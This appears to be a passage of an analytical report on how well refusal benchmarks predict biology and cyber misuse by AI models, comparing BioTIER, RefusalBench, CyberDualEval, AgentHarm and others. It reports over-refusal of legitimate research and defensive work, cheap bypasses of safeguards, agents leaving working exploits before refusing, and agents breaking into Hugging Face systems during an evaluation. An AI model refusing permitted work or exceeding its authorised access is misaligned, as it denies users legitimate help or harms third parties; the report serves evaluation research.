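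Fable's filters block most biology research tasks and high-risk cyber tasks, such as writing exploits and penetration testing (authorized attacks on a system to find its weaknesses). *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (Pogorelec, 2026) explains that Anthropic then has an older model answer the blocked requests. Claude Opus 4.8 answers the cyber requests, and Claude Opus 5 answers the biology requests. A researcher who submits a list of harmful requests to Fable may therefore be grading answers from three models.

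Anthropic can also relax the safeguards for one domain at a time. *Made with Fable 5.1*, which is about the previous version, describes an access program that gives life scientists safeguards suited to professional biology research and leaves the other safeguards in place. Even within cybersecurity, that version of Fable could search for software vulnerabilities but not develop exploits for them.

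Few ordinary tests would detect the difference between the two products. On Terminal-Bench-Science, a test of scientific research, Fable 5.2 scores 74.6 percent and Mythos 5.2 scores 75.3 percent. Anthropic's *Claude Mythos 5.2* attributes the gap to tasks on which Fable's safeguards intervene. HarmBench would probably show a small gap too, even though Anthropic offers Mythos for professional work that Fable's filters block. The products should behave alike on the 277 text items outside HarmBench's cyber and chemical-biological categories. The model they share would probably refuse most of the other 123 even without Fable's filters, because those items are openly harmful.

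The same problem affects comparisons between versions. In Anthropic's early testing, Fable 5.2 blocked about 55 percent fewer requests than Fable 5.1, with drops of about 60 percent in cybersecurity and 40 percent in biology. Anthropic considers the new safeguards as robust as the old ones. A drop in blocks could mean that the filters have become more precise or weaker, and a general refusal score would be much the same in either case. To tell which happened, evaluators need to test both versions on harmful and legitimate requests in each domain, including under attack.

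## How general refusal scores compare with expert biology tests

Three biology tests published in 2026 contain both dangerous and legitimate questions. They are the closest available check on what a HarmBench score predicts, because they include the kind of dual-use request that HarmBench's team removed.

### BioTIER's three tiers

The largest of the three is *BioTIER* (Marshall, Medeiros and colleagues, 2026), from the biosecurity organization SecureBio. Fifteen specialists with doctorates wrote its 542 prompts, which are sorted by risk.

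| Tier | Prompts | Content | Who should get an answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Catastrophe Avoidance | 249 | The small body of knowledge that could help cause a catastrophe | No general user |
| Biomedical dual-use research of concern | 149 | Methods with real scientific uses and notable potential for misuse | Verified researchers |
| Related Biology | 144 | Ordinary biology, and harmless questions about risky subjects | Everyone |

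A model should refuse the first 398 prompts when the user is a member of the public, and it should answer the other 144. The specialists varied the length, tone and directness of the prompts, and how much expertise each one implied, so that a model couldn't do well just by reacting to alarming words. Experts reviewed every prompt in three rounds.

Marshall and colleagues tested 52 models from ten developers between April and June 2026. They ran each prompt ten times and made no attempt to evade safeguards. A block by the provider's filter counted as a refusal. Three small language models classified each remaining reply by vote, based on whether it contained the requested content. A full answer with a warning counted as an answer, while a reply with only generic information counted as a refusal. The three models agreed on about 96 percent of replies.

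### Refusal across 52 models

The models refused between 5.6 percent (DeepSeek-V3.1) and 96.4 percent (Claude Sonnet 4.6) of the hazardous prompts. Half of the models refused less than about 40 percent, and no open-weight model refused more than 47.1 percent.

These rates combine two tiers of prompts that call for different policies. A model that refused every catastrophe prompt and answered every dual-use one would score 63 percent, so a middling score could reflect a deliberate and defensible choice. Such a policy can't explain the lowest scores. DeepSeek-V3.1 answered 379 of the 398 prompts, so it answered at least 230 of the 249 catastrophe prompts.

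Refusal rates can differ widely between models from the same company. Claude Sonnet 4.5 refused about 90 percent of the hazardous prompts, but the smaller Claude Haiku 4.5 refused only 41.1 percent. Claude Opus 4 also refused about 90 percent, against 28.1 percent for Claude Sonnet 4. Marshall and colleagues attribute these gaps to Anthropic's practice of putting its strongest protections on its most capable models. That may be sensible, since a weaker model can give less help with causing harm. But refusal rates don't always fall with model size. OpenAI's GPT-5 refused 73.4 percent, GPT-5 mini 46.9 percent, and the still smaller GPT-5 nano 59.6 percent.

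Marshall and colleagues also ran a principal component analysis, a close relative of factor analysis, on refusals across all 542 prompts. The main component reflects how often a model refuses and accounts for 61 percent of the variation. The second reflects which prompts it refuses and accounts for 10 percent. Anthropic's models score differently from other models on the second component because they more often refuse conceptual questions as well as practical ones. But a prompt's practicality correlates with this component at only 0.36, so most of this component remains unexplained.

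Refusals within biology therefore reflect a strong general tendency, as they do across broader lists. Cautious models mostly refuse everything that permissive models refuse, plus other prompts, although two of xAI's Grok models depart from this pattern. As a result, an attacker gains little by combining models. DeepSeek-V3.1 alone answered 379 prompts, and adding the other 51 models raised the total to just 388. A leading model's high refusal rate offers limited protection if a permissive model can give equally good answers.

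### The same models on general tests

Marshall and colleagues don't report how BioTIER scores relate to HarmBench scores, and published results allow only a small comparison. The Future of Life Institute's score sheet has HarmBench results for six models, and BioTIER includes three of them in the same versions. The Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Stanfords HELM AIR Benchmark* (2025) covers those three on AIR-Bench, another general safety test. In the table, the BioTIER figures for Claude and Gemini come from Marshall and colleagues' counts of answered prompts.

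| Model | HarmBench | AIR-Bench | BioTIER, hazardous prompts refused |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 98% | 93% | 73% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 92% | 90% | 90% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 65% | 74% | 11% |

Three pairs of scores from HarmBench and BioTIER are too few for a meaningful rank correlation, because two unrelated tests would put three models in the same order one time in six. Only the levels and spreads of the scores can be compared.

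Judging by its HarmBench score, Gemini 2.5 Pro should have refused about two-thirds of hazardous biology requests, but it refused only about one in nine. A lenient policy on dual-use research can't explain this gap, because the model must have answered at least 204 of the 249 catastrophe prompts. The same method overestimates GPT-5's refusal rate by 25 percentage points and is nearly right for Claude Sonnet 4.5. GPT-5 scored slightly higher than Claude on both general tests, but Claude scored much higher on BioTIER.

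The three models' scores span 33 points on HarmBench and 79 points on BioTIER. Averages over the full pools also suggest that the biology prompts are harder for models to refuse. The 81 models that Stewart and colleagues analyzed had an average HarmBench pass rate of 0.67, while the 52 models tested on BioTIER refused about 45 percent of the hazardous prompts on average. But the pools contain different models, and the HELM results in the table date from about five months before the BioTIER runs, so developers may have changed their safeguards in between.

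### A theme that most models answered

One theme in BioTIER's top tier is a blind spot for nearly the whole industry. Marshall and colleagues keep it anonymous for safety. It has 12 prompts, and 36 of the 52 models answered all of them. Even Claude Sonnet 4.6, the most cautious model, answered six. (A model counts here as answering a prompt if it refused in no more than six of the ten runs.)

Leaving out this theme can make a model's score look better. Claude Opus 4.8 answered 22 of the 398 hazardous prompts, and ten of those 22 belong to the theme.

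| Prompts counted | Refused | Refusal rate |
|---|---|---|
| All hazardous prompts | 376 of 398 | 94.5% |
| Without the missed theme | 374 of 386 | 96.9% |
| The missed theme alone | 2 of 12 | 16.7% |

If the specialists had not thought of this theme, Opus 4.8 would have scored 2.4 points higher, and its score would not have shown that it answers five in six prompts on the subject. Opus 4.8 refused 92.8 percent of the catastrophe prompts and 97.3 percent of the less dangerous dual-use prompts. Without the theme, it would have refused 96.6 percent of the catastrophe prompts, and the two rates would be almost the same.

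Almost every model does badly on the theme, so leaving it out would hardly change the ranking. Two benchmarks can therefore rank models identically while sharing a serious gap in coverage. HarmBench's 56 chemical and biological items leave much more room for such gaps than BioTIER's 398 do.

Marshall and colleagues don't establish why so many models miss the theme. Developers may have overlooked it, or they may disagree that the information is dangerous enough to withhold. Sorting prompts into tiers also depends on expert judgment, as the team acknowledges, so a prompt that every model answers might occasionally be in the wrong tier. In any of these cases, a developer needs to know about the disagreement, and a score that left out the theme wouldn't show it.

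### Scores that change within weeks

On July 2, five to seven weeks after the first runs, Marshall and colleagues repeated the test on four leading models using the same prompts and grading.

| Model | Hazardous prompts refused, May | July | Change in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 94.9% | 95.0% | 0 |
| Grok 4.20 | 80.2% | 68.0% | −12 |
| GPT-5.5 | 67.2% | 52.3% | −15 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 45.5% | 73.5% | +28 |

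Gemini moved from last place to second. In May, all of its refusals came from the model itself, but in July almost all came from a filter, so Google had probably added or tightened one. The four models' scores for answering harmless questions changed by about two points at most.

FAR.AI tested Gemini 3.1 Pro at around the same time as the second run and found that its filters blocked 99 percent of plain biology requests, compared with 73.5 percent on BioTIER. Part of the difference may come from dual-use research that Google means to allow, but even within one domain, results on openly dangerous requests can differ widely from results on a broader set written by specialists.

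SecureBio now repeats the test regularly. Its *Longitudinal Tracking of BioTIER Performance* (2026) reports that Claude Opus 5.5 answered 37.3 percent of the harmless prompts on October 29 and 56.7 percent on November 5, or roughly 28 more of the 144. It continued to refuse about 99 percent of the hazardous prompts. The change in Grok 4.7 matters more because it involved hazardous prompts. Its refusals of these fell from 88.5 percent in early October to about 80 percent in November, while it answered 97 to 99 percent of the harmless ones throughout. In both cases, the change came from the provider's filter blocking less often.

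The filter for Opus 5.5 blocked fewer requests because it was more precise, at least against plain requests. This fits Anthropic's report that it had reduced false alarms since Fable 5.1.

### The cost of refusing more

Most models answered more than 98 percent of BioTIER's harmless prompts. The exceptions are mostly the Claude models that do best on the hazardous prompts. Claude Sonnet 4.6 refused more hazardous prompts than any other model, but it answered only 76.3 percent of the harmless ones. Of the 33 harmless prompts it usually refused, 23 were among the 60 on subjects close to hazardous ones, such as the history of biological weapons programs. The other ten were about ordinary biology, including protein engineering.

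*RefusalBench* (Weidener, Brkić and colleagues, 2026) tests whether models recognize danger or just avoid the subject. It uses 47 sets of three prompts about computational protein design. The prompts in each set describe the same task at different levels of risk and differ mainly in the protein or organism involved. In one set, the user wants to design a protein that binds tightly to a target, which is a human growth-factor receptor in the benign version, a protein from the tuberculosis bacterium in the borderline version, and a bacterial toxin in the dual-use version.

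The team gave these 141 prompts to 19 models, five times each, and had three language models classify most of the replies. They separately tested 15 openly harmful requests that stated no research purpose. Overall refusal rates on the research prompts ranged from 0.1 percent for Llama 3.3 70B to 94.6 percent for Moonshot AI's Kimi K2.6.

To measure how well each model distinguished risky requests from benign ones, Weidener and colleagues used Youden's J, a statistic that medical researchers use to evaluate diagnostic tests:

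J = share of dual-use prompts refused − share of benign prompts refused.

J is the share of dual-use prompts a model refuses minus the share of benign prompts it refuses. It is 1 for a model that refuses every dual-use prompt and no benign ones, and 0 for a model that refuses both kinds equally often, including one that refuses everything or nothing. Kimi K2.6 refused 95.3 percent of dual-use prompts and 91.5 percent of benign ones, so its J is 0.038. Grok 4.20 refused 81.7 percent of dual-use prompts and 3.0 percent of benign ones, so its J is 0.787.

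| Model | Openly harmful | Dual-use | Benign | All 141 research prompts | J |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kimi K2.6 | 100% | 95.3% | 91.5% | 94.6% | 0.038 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 100% | 100% | 76.6% | 90.9% | 0.234 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 100% | 100% | 32.3% | 74.6% | 0.677 |
| GPT-5.5 | 100% | 87.7% | 57.9% | 65.8% | 0.298 |
| Grok 4.20 | 100% | 81.7% | 3.0% | 46.3% | 0.787 |
| GPT-5.4 Mini | 10.7% | 42.1% | 4.3% | 20.7% | 0.379 |
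| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 96.0% | 17.0% | 3.8% | 7.8% | 0.132 |
| Nemotron 3 Super 120B | 89.3% | 6.8% | 0.4% | 2.7% | 0.064 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 1.3% | 0.4% | 0.0% | 0.1% | 0.004 |

Of the 19 models, the one with the highest refusal rate is nearly the worst at discriminating, and the best discriminator ranks seventh by refusal rate. More refusal can also make discrimination worse. Claude Opus 4.5 and 4.6 already refused every dual-use prompt, so none of the 23 additional prompts that Opus 4.7 refused were dual-use. Of those 23, 21 were benign, and the discrimination score, J, fell from about 0.67 to 0.23.

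BioTIER's figures can be combined in the same way, by adding the share of hazardous prompts refused to the share of harmless prompts answered and subtracting 1. In November, this gave about 0.56 for Claude Opus 5.5 and 0.78 for Grok 4.7, although Opus 5.5 refused far more of the hazardous prompts.

### What Youden's J leaves out

J gives the two refusal rates equal weight, which may be wrong for catastrophic misuse. A model with a lower J can be the better choice when the harm is severe enough. Suppose that one request in 10,000 is hazardous and that *RefusalBench*'s rates apply. Claude Opus 4.7 refuses 18.3 percentage points more of the hazardous requests than Grok 4.20 does and 73.6 points more of the benign ones, so it would block about 40,000 additional legitimate requests for each additional hazardous one it stopped. That would be far too many for most kinds of misuse, but someone who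 thinks a single answer could contribute to a pandemic might accept it.

Using J also assumes that models should refuse the dual-use prompts, which is doubtful. The prompts have a research purpose, and designing a protein that binds to a toxin can be a step toward an antidote. *RefusalBench* mainly tests how models treat legitimate research requests. Weidener and colleagues, who wrote it, work for Applied Scientific Intelligence, a company that builds research tools and so has reason to care about unnecessary refusals. This doesn't make the measurements wrong, but it may help explain why they describe Opus 4.7's change as a regression. The tests don't include attacks, so they can't show whether the stricter safeguards made misuse harder.

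A refusal count also misses answers that are partly helpful. Nine of the 18 frontier models refused fewer than half of the dual-use prompts and gave hedged, incomplete help on at least a tenth of them. Gemini 3.1 Pro gave such help on 64.3 percent. Weidener and colleagues did not check how useful this help was.

Refusal rates also depend on the instructions a company or user gives the model in advance. On a subset of 36 prompts, the team replaced the original instructions with four alternatives. Rates for the two Claude models tested varied by at most 6.7 points. Rates for three models from other developers varied by 26.7 to 86.7 points, mainly because one alternative was an instruction to refuse whenever in doubt.

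### How well one biology test predicts another

HarmBench's requests are mostly openly harmful, like the 15 in *RefusalBench*'s separate set. Comparing refusals on that set with refusals on the dual-use prompts therefore tests, within biology, whether refusing openly harmful requests like HarmBench's predicts refusing dual-use ones.

Spearman's rank correlation measures how similarly two tests order the same models, from −1 for opposite orders to 1 for the same order. Across all 19 models, the correlation between refusal of openly harmful requests and refusal of dual-use ones is 0.89. Models therefore rank similarly on both, but their refusal rates can be much lower on dual-use requests. Gemini 3.1 Pro refused 96.0 percent of the openly harmful requests and 17.0 percent of the dual-use ones, and Nemotron 3 Super 120B refused 89.3 and 6.8 percent. A refusal rate above 90 percent on openly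 harmful requests is compatible with almost any rate on dual-use requests.

Low refusal of dual-use prompts is often appropriate, so this drop isn't necessarily a safety failure. But it shows that a model's refusals of openly harmful biology requests are a poor guide to how it will respond to requests that resemble research.

Different teams wrote the biology tests *RefusalBench* and BioTIER, and ten models appear in both. Neither team compared the two tests, but their published figures give a rank correlation of 0.87 between refusal of BioTIER's hazardous prompts and refusal of *RefusalBench*'s dual-use ones. Four of the ten models are from Anthropic, and those four refuse the most on both tests. With only one model from each of the seven developers, the correlation falls to 0.71, though that figure is rough with so few models.

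Kimi K2.6 accounts for most of the disagreement. It refused 95.3 percent of *RefusalBench*'s dual-use prompts but only about 19 percent of BioTIER's hazardous ones. Weidener and colleagues counted blocks by intermediary services as refusals, so their prompts may have passed through a filter that SecureBio's did not. Whatever the cause, the two papers place the model at opposite ends of the range, so relying on only one of them could be misleading.

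Refusal rates can vary almost as much within protein design. On benign prompts about human proteins, the four Claude models refused 10.1 percent of requests to predict a protein's structure and 83.6 percent of requests to design an enzyme. On borderline prompts, they refused 35 percent of requests to write analysis code and every request for the other seven kinds of task, so an average over all eight is a poor guide to any one of them. Almost all of their refusals had the same stated reason, which Weidener and colleagues take as a sign of a standard policy filter.

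### Hazards concealed in the data

BioTIER and *RefusalBench* put the relevant information in the prompt. Scientists often give AI agents files as well, and the danger may be apparent only from the files. Wintermute, Bhasin and colleagues (2026) designed *BioSecBench-Refusal* around this possibility. The team, mostly from the companies American Wetware and LatchBio, had 14 experts write 107 tasks.

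The 61 routine tasks come from published research and often contain words that sound dangerous. One is a request for molecules that bind to a snake toxin, as in work on antivenom. The other 46 tasks are fictional, and their ordinary language hides a hazard. One is a request for help producing a protein, and an agent has to examine the attached sequence to discover that it is toxic.

Wintermute and colleagues tested 16 combinations of a model and the software that runs it as an agent, three times on each task. Refusal ranged from 7 to 74 percent on the routine tasks and from 1 to 62 percent on the concealed hazards. Nearly every combination refused the routine tasks more often than the hazards, so J would be negative for those combinations if the routine tasks counted as benign. Counting them that way would be a little unfair, because they include some work that a cautious developer might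 reasonably decline. But an agent that could recognize the hazards should still refuse them more often than published research.

The two refusal rates correlated at 0.91 across the 16 combinations. Those that refused more of the legitimate work also refused more of the hazardous work, which is what general caution would produce. The correlation therefore doesn't show that both tests measure the recognition of danger. A model that tends to refuse biology prompts will have one of the highest refusal rates on any list of them, whether or not it can tell which are dangerous.

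Most of the refusals came from the provider's filters, which can act before the agent has examined the files. For example, a filter blocked 40 percent of GPT-5.5's routine tasks, and the model refused only another 4 percent after working on them. Such filters respond largely to the wording of a request, and the concealed hazards were written to avoid suspicious wording.

Wintermute and colleagues also asked the agents to judge whether each task was acceptable instead of carrying it out. GPT-5.5 and Grok then identified between 14.5 and 19.6 percent of the concealed hazards, compared with 13 percent when they were just given the task. The improvement is small, and filters stopped so many runs that few judgments were left to count. About a tenth of all runs produced no usable result, and the team counted these as not blocked, which lowers the refusal rates somewhat.

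These agents may have missed hazards because they never inspected the right file, or because they didn't understand what it contained. Neither failure would affect a HarmBench score, since the harmful purpose is explicit in the text of its requests.

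## Cyber misuse and harmful tasks carried out by agents

The agents that Wintermute and colleagues tested could, at least in principle, have found each biological hazard by inspecting the right file. A cybersecurity task may contain no comparable evidence of harm. Security testers routinely break into servers at the owners' request, and a criminal could run exactly the same commands without permission.

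HarmBench largely avoids this problem because it excludes dual-use requests. Even so, a few of its openly harmful cybercrime items still favored one developer's models after Stewart and colleagues had matched models within each category. A list of requests is also a poor test of cyber misuse because much of the harm comes from using tools over many steps and results in a stolen file or an encrypted disk rather than text.

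Capability also improves quickly. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 describes a test in which models tried to turn known crashes in an old version of Firefox into working exploits, programs that use a flaw to do something unauthorized. Claude Opus 5, the company's previous release, succeeded in 131 of 250 attempts, and Mythos 5.1 succeeded in 245. If both models wrongly accepted one in a hundred such requests, their refusal rates would be the same, but Mythos 5.1 would produce nearly twice as many exploits.

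### What a claim of permission is worth

At the National Collegiate Cyber Defense Competition, student teams defend live computer systems against professional attackers. Campbell, Kale and colleagues (2026), in *Defensive Refusal Bias*, analyzed 2,390 requests for help from these students, all of them legitimate. The three models they studied refused 12.2 percent of the requests overall and 43.8 percent of those about making a system harder to attack. The models date from 2024, so these rates are not current.

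The models refused 21.8 percent of requests that said the work was authorized, compared with 11.6 percent of the others. Students might have claimed authorization mainly when asking for something risky, so the team also removed the claim from refused requests and tried them again. The refusal rate on the same set of tasks fell from 21.8 to 13.7 percent. But the published rates imply that only about 140 requests made the claim, so the drop is roughly eleven refusals, and the models might have answered some of those on a second try even with the claim left in.

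Campbell and colleagues suggest that models have learned to treat such claims as suspect because attackers make them too. This is reasonable, since a model in a chat window usually can't check who owns a server. *A Content-Based Framework for Cybersecurity Refusal Decisions in Large Language Models* (Linder, Segal and colleagues, 2026) proposes ignoring stated intent and judging the technical content. The criteria are how much an answer contributes to an attack, how risky and how complex the attack is, how much the answer helps defenders, and how often legitimate users ask for it.

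Anthropic already has a rule of this type. Fable 5.1's filters allow users to search for flaws in source code but not in compiled programs, because defenders usually have the source code and attackers often don't. The rule is easy to apply, but it will sometimes be wrong, since anyone can read open-source code and some defenders have only the compiled program. No rule about content can distinguish an owner from an intruder who sends the same request. Anthropic partly addresses this problem by vetting organizations before giving them looser safeguards.

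### From finding a flaw to exploiting it

HarmBench grades a single short answer. An agent may work for hours, reading files, running commands and adjusting its plan to the results. An evaluator can check what the agent accomplished, such as whether it retrieved a secret from a test server. The agent can also refuse at any point, including after it has done most of the harm.

*CyberDualEval* (Saebo, Piccoli and colleagues, 2026) tested ten models on 430 pieces of vulnerable software. For each piece, the models had three separate tasks: find and explain a flaw, demonstrate that a described flaw is real, and write an exploit that achieves something unauthorized. The researchers counted explanations as safe and exploits as risky. Demonstrations can be either, because some only crash a program while others are nearly attacks. Three security experts rated how much more work it would take to weaponize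 each demonstration, and the researchers classed 157 as low-risk and 273 as high-risk. Pairs of ratings agreed on that classification 82 percent of the time, so even experts sometimes disagree about which demonstrations are high-risk.

The last column below covers only the risky jobs whose results the team could check automatically.

| Model | Low-risk demonstrations refused | High-risk demonstrations refused | Risky jobs completed |
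|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 100% | 100% | 0% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 100% | 100% | 0% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 93% | 76% | 22% |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 4% | 13% | 41% |
| GLM 5.3 (open-weight) | 0% | 0% | at least 59% |

Three other GPT models also refused every demonstration and every exploit. All five would get a perfect score on a list of harmful cyber requests, even though they didn't distinguish risky demonstrations from harmless ones. Opus 4.8 refused harmless demonstrations more often than risky ones.

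Saebo and colleagues score discrimination with a measure equivalent to Youden's J. A service that answered every request for an explanation and refused everything else would score 430/587, or 0.733. GPT-6 Astra did almost exactly that and scored 0.724, the best of the ten. Opus 5.5 also refused about half of the requests to find and explain a flaw.

Filters and automatic switches to an older model accounted for 99.5 percent of the refusals by the seven closed models. The team stopped the test at each switch and recorded a refusal, so Opus 5.5's perfect record doesn't include what the older model would have written for a real user.

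A model can also refuse after it has done harmful work. Opus 4.8 processed an average of about 247,000 tokens before refusing. In 12 cases, Opus 4.8 or GPT-5.6 Terra left a working exploit or high-risk demonstration in its workspace before refusing, and an evaluation that only counts refusals would score all 12 as safe.

### Agents altered to refuse less

*Measuring Safety Alignment Effects in Autonomous Security Agents* (David and Gervais, 2026) studied the effect of refusal training by comparing four open-weight models with third-party versions altered to refuse less. Comparing two companies' agents can't show this effect, because the agents differ in so much else. Both versions of each model ran in the same harness, the software that gives a model its tools and carries out its commands. They attempted the same 30 authorized security tasks, which included locating a flaw, showing that an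 attacker could reach it, and confirming that a repair worked. Each task was run with the same five random seeds, which set the chance element in a model's output, giving 150 matched pairs of runs per model.

The altered version of Gemma 4 31B succeeded in 21 runs, and the original succeeded in one. No pair of runs had two successes, so the outcomes differed in 22 pairs. One plausible explanation is that safety training had been holding the original back.

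Two findings rule out refusals as the explanation for the gap. Neither version refused even once. David and Gervais also gave every model 20 ordinary coding tasks unrelated to security, and the altered Gemma models improved even more on those.

| Model | Security tasks, original | Security tasks, altered | Ordinary coding, original | Ordinary coding, altered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 4 31B | 0.7% | 14.0% | 0% | 39% |
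| Gemma 4 26B | 0.0% | 10.7% | 0% | 41% |
| Qwen2.5-Coder 7B | 5.3% | 2.0% | 1% | 1% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 3.3% | 0.0% | 1% | 0% |

The zero scores for the original Gemma models are suspicious. A 31-billion-parameter model should manage some simple coding tasks, so the original probably worked badly with this harness. In a stricter version of the harness, the original 31-billion-parameter model failed all 50 runs because of errors in using the tools. For Llama, the altered model had more trouble with tools than the original, failing to use them properly in 124 of 150 runs, compared with 35 for the original.

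David and Gervais therefore describe the altered models as imperfect counterfactuals. An ideal comparison would change only the tendency to refuse, but editing or retraining a model can also change its general ability and how it uses tools. The study can't measure how much safety training hinders a defender, or how much removing it would help an attacker. It does show that two agents with refusal rates of zero can differ twentyfold in how often they succeed.

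### AgentHarm and what agent benchmarks predict

The same confusion between willingness and ability affects AgentHarm, a benchmark that gives an agent harmful tasks requiring several steps. Its public test set has 44 basic tasks in eight categories of harm. Each task has a list of criteria, and the score is the average share that the agent meets. The July 2026 audit *Safety, or Just Capability?* turned this into a safety score:

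safety = 1 − average share of criteria met.

An agent can get a safety score of 0.60 by refusing 60 percent of the tasks and completing the rest, or by refusing nothing and making so many mistakes that it meets only 40 percent of the criteria. Of the 18 models in the audit's main comparison, the small Llama 3.1 8B had the highest safety score, at 0.89. It also produced valid output on only 116 of 300 items in another agent test, so incompetence may explain part of its score. Such a model could become more dangerous if it got better at using tools, even if it refused just as often.

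The audit team tried to separate safety from capability statistically. They measured each model's knowledge with two standard tests, MMLU and GPQA, and ranked the models by knowledge, by safety score and by an outcome of interest. They then removed from the safety and outcome ranks whatever the knowledge rank predicted, and correlated what was left. If the correlation is positive, models that are safer than their knowledge would suggest also do better than expected on the outcome. The adjustment can't remove differences in skill with tools, which neither test measures.

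The table gives these adjusted correlations for 17 to 21 models from 2024 and 2025. R-Judge tests whether a model can distinguish safe from unsafe records of agents' actions, and the correlations use the share of safe records it recognizes as safe. InjecAgent tests whether an agent resists malicious instructions hidden in the data it reads.

| Benchmark | Success at customer-service tasks | Avoiding blackmail and leaks | Safety under jailbreaks | Refusing plainly harmful prompts |
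|---|---|---|---|---|
| R-Judge | −0.09 | +0.37 | −0.11 | +0.06 |
| InjecAgent | +0.16 | +0.28 | +0.21 | Not reported |
| AgentHarm | −0.23 | +0.13 | +0.72 | +0.24 |

The only strong correlation is between AgentHarm and a jailbreak test built on StrongREJECT's prompts. This is not surprising, since both measure compliance with harmful requests, but it is some evidence that resistance in chat carries over to tasks with tools. The interval is wide, from +0.17 to +0.97, and two models are missing because they had no valid AgentHarm result. If both had scored as very safe, the interval would include zero.

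The correlation of +0.24 between AgentHarm and refusal of XSTest's plainly harmful prompts is the most direct evidence here on whether a refusal list predicts an agent's behavior. The correlation is weak, but with 17 models an approximate 95 percent confidence interval runs from about −0.3 to +0.7, so the true relationship could be slightly negative or as strong as the one with jailbreaks. A study would need about 135 models to have an 80 percent chance of detecting a true correlation of 0.24.

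The narrow range of refusal rates on plainly harmful prompts further weakens the evidence. Every model refused between 83 and 100 percent of these prompts, with a standard deviation of 4.5 points. On the jailbreak test, which covered more models, it was 28.5 points. The correlation may therefore be lower only because the plain prompts barely distinguished the models.

The audit's team learned from their own data how misleading small samples can be. With seven models, scores on R-Judge and AgentHarm had a correlation of −0.64, which suggested that models better at recognizing safe behavior were worse at refusing harmful tasks. With 18 models, the correlation was +0.02. When the team drew seven models at random from the 18, a quarter of the draws gave a correlation of at least 0.5, positive or negative.

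### Cyber and general results for one model

Developers sometimes publish general and cyber results for the same model, but the tests rarely match. Anthropic tested Fable 5.1 without the production filters on plainly harmful requests in 16 policy areas and seven languages. It also reported results from Gray Swan, an outside tester that used an automated attacker to try to get cyber information from the model while the model's safeguards were on.

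| Test of Fable 5.1 | Attack | Production filters | Harmful or useful answer withheld |
|---|---|---|---|
| General harmful requests, no system prompt | No | Off | 94.67% |
| General harmful requests, claude.ai system prompt | No | Off | 99.53% |
| Harmful cyber queries | Yes | On | 100 of 100 |
| Dual-use cyber queries | Yes | On | 98 of 100 |

The cyber result is better than the general result obtained without a system prompt, even though only the cyber test involved an attacker. The filters were on in only one of the tests, so the figures can't show whether the model itself is more careful about cyber requests. Even so, the general figure would poorly predict what a user of the finished product could get.

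The general score is also a poor predictor of how robustness changes between versions. Without a system prompt, Fable 5.1 had the lowest general score of the five Claude models compared, 2.3 points below Fable 5. But the two were about equally robust when Anthropic's automated attacker tried to make them carry out cyberattacks. Most of the gap in general score between Fable 5.1 and Opus 5, which scored 96.34 percent, came from requests about illegal drugs.

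Over-refusal can differ even more between domains. Fable 5 refused 0.59 percent of harmless requests in Anthropic's general test on claude.ai. According to *Claude Fable 5’s Benchmark Problems*, the testing company Vals AI reported that the model refused nearly 100 percent of the company's biology and cybersecurity questions. A security team that relied on the general figure would have wrongly expected to use the model without interruption.

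### Whether refusal stops unskilled users

Defenders of refusal tests can accept all this and still argue that refusal in chat screens out unskilled users. A skilled attacker may find a way around a refusal, but a teenager who types a plain request for ransomware will probably give up. On this view, a high score on HarmBench's plain requests is useful evidence about the largest group of potential misusers. Unskilled users are also the people a capable model could help most. Saebo and colleagues cite a report from Anthropic that engineers with no security background used an earlier model, Claude Mythos Preview, to get working exploits overnight.

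The evidence supports part of this argument. Five of the seven closed models in *CyberDualEval* refused every risky request when nobody tried to evade their safeguards, so a novice using only those five models would have got no exploit from them.

But refusal rates can fall even without a deliberate attack. Saebo and colleagues added a sentence of ordinary context, such as a reason for wanting help, to requests for 50 of the tasks. GPT-5.6 Terra refused 54.5 percent of the risky requests without context and between 20.8 and 50.6 percent with it, depending on the sentence. Opus 5.5 still refused every risky request but became less willing to answer safe ones. Deliberate attacks may also be cheap. FAR.AI estimates that defeating Grok 4.5's cyber safeguards would cost $24, assuming the attacker had access to its toolkit.

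A novice can also choose another model. The three open-weight models in *CyberDualEval* each refused at most ten of 1,290 requests, and they completed 59 to 64 percent of the risky jobs that the team could check. Switching takes little skill, because other companies host these models online. Defenders have switched too. In July 2026, OpenAI agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face, which hosts AI models, during a cybersecurity evaluation. Leading commercial models refused to help its staff respond to the break-in, so they used open-weight ones.

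The 59 to 64 percent probably overstates what a novice could achieve. Saebo and colleagues supplied the vulnerable software, a description of the flaw and a working harness, and many of the flaws already had public exploits. A novice would have to choose a target, find a flaw in it and avoid getting caught. Refusal by one company's model may still stop people who are impulsive or who don't know about the alternatives. Neither *CyberDualEval* nor Anthropic's tests measured how many novices gave up after a refusal and how many went elsewhere.

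## From a model's compliance to real-world uplift

Suppose one person asks a model how to make a weapon, gets a refusal and then finds the instructions in a library. Another person gets an answer, follows it and fails because it was wrong. A refusal rate counts the first case as a success for safety and the second as a failure, even though only the first person ended up with correct instructions.

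### The steps between a request and harm

For a model to contribute to harm, someone has to attempt it, the model has to answer, the answer has to be accurate, the user has to be able to act on it, and the outcome has to be one that wouldn't have happened anyway. The chance of all five is a product of conditional probabilities, meaning that each one assumes the earlier steps have happened:

P(harm due to the model) = P(attempt) × P(answer) × P(accurate) × P(user can act) × P(would not have happened anyway).

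Uplift concerns a person who is already trying, so it is the product of the last four factors. A refusal test measures only one of them, P(answer). In this invented example, the strong model refuses 90 percent of requests and the weak model refuses 40 percent.

| Model (invented) | Answers | Accurate | User can act | Would not have happened anyway | Uplift |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strong | 10% | 80% | 30% | 50% | 1.2% |
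| Weak | 60% | 10% | 10% | 20% | 0.12% |

The strong model refuses far more requests than the weak one but provides ten times the uplift. It would have to refuse 99 percent of requests to bring its uplift down to the weak model's. Even if the weak model answered every request, its uplift would be only 0.2 percent.

The formula leaves out that a wrong answer can set a user back, which would make uplift negative. It can also mislead when the numbers come from studies of different groups of people. Someone skilled enough to get past a model's safeguards is probably also better than average at using the answer, so multiplying an expert's success at jailbreaking by a novice's success in the laboratory could underestimate uplift.

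### Help compared with what

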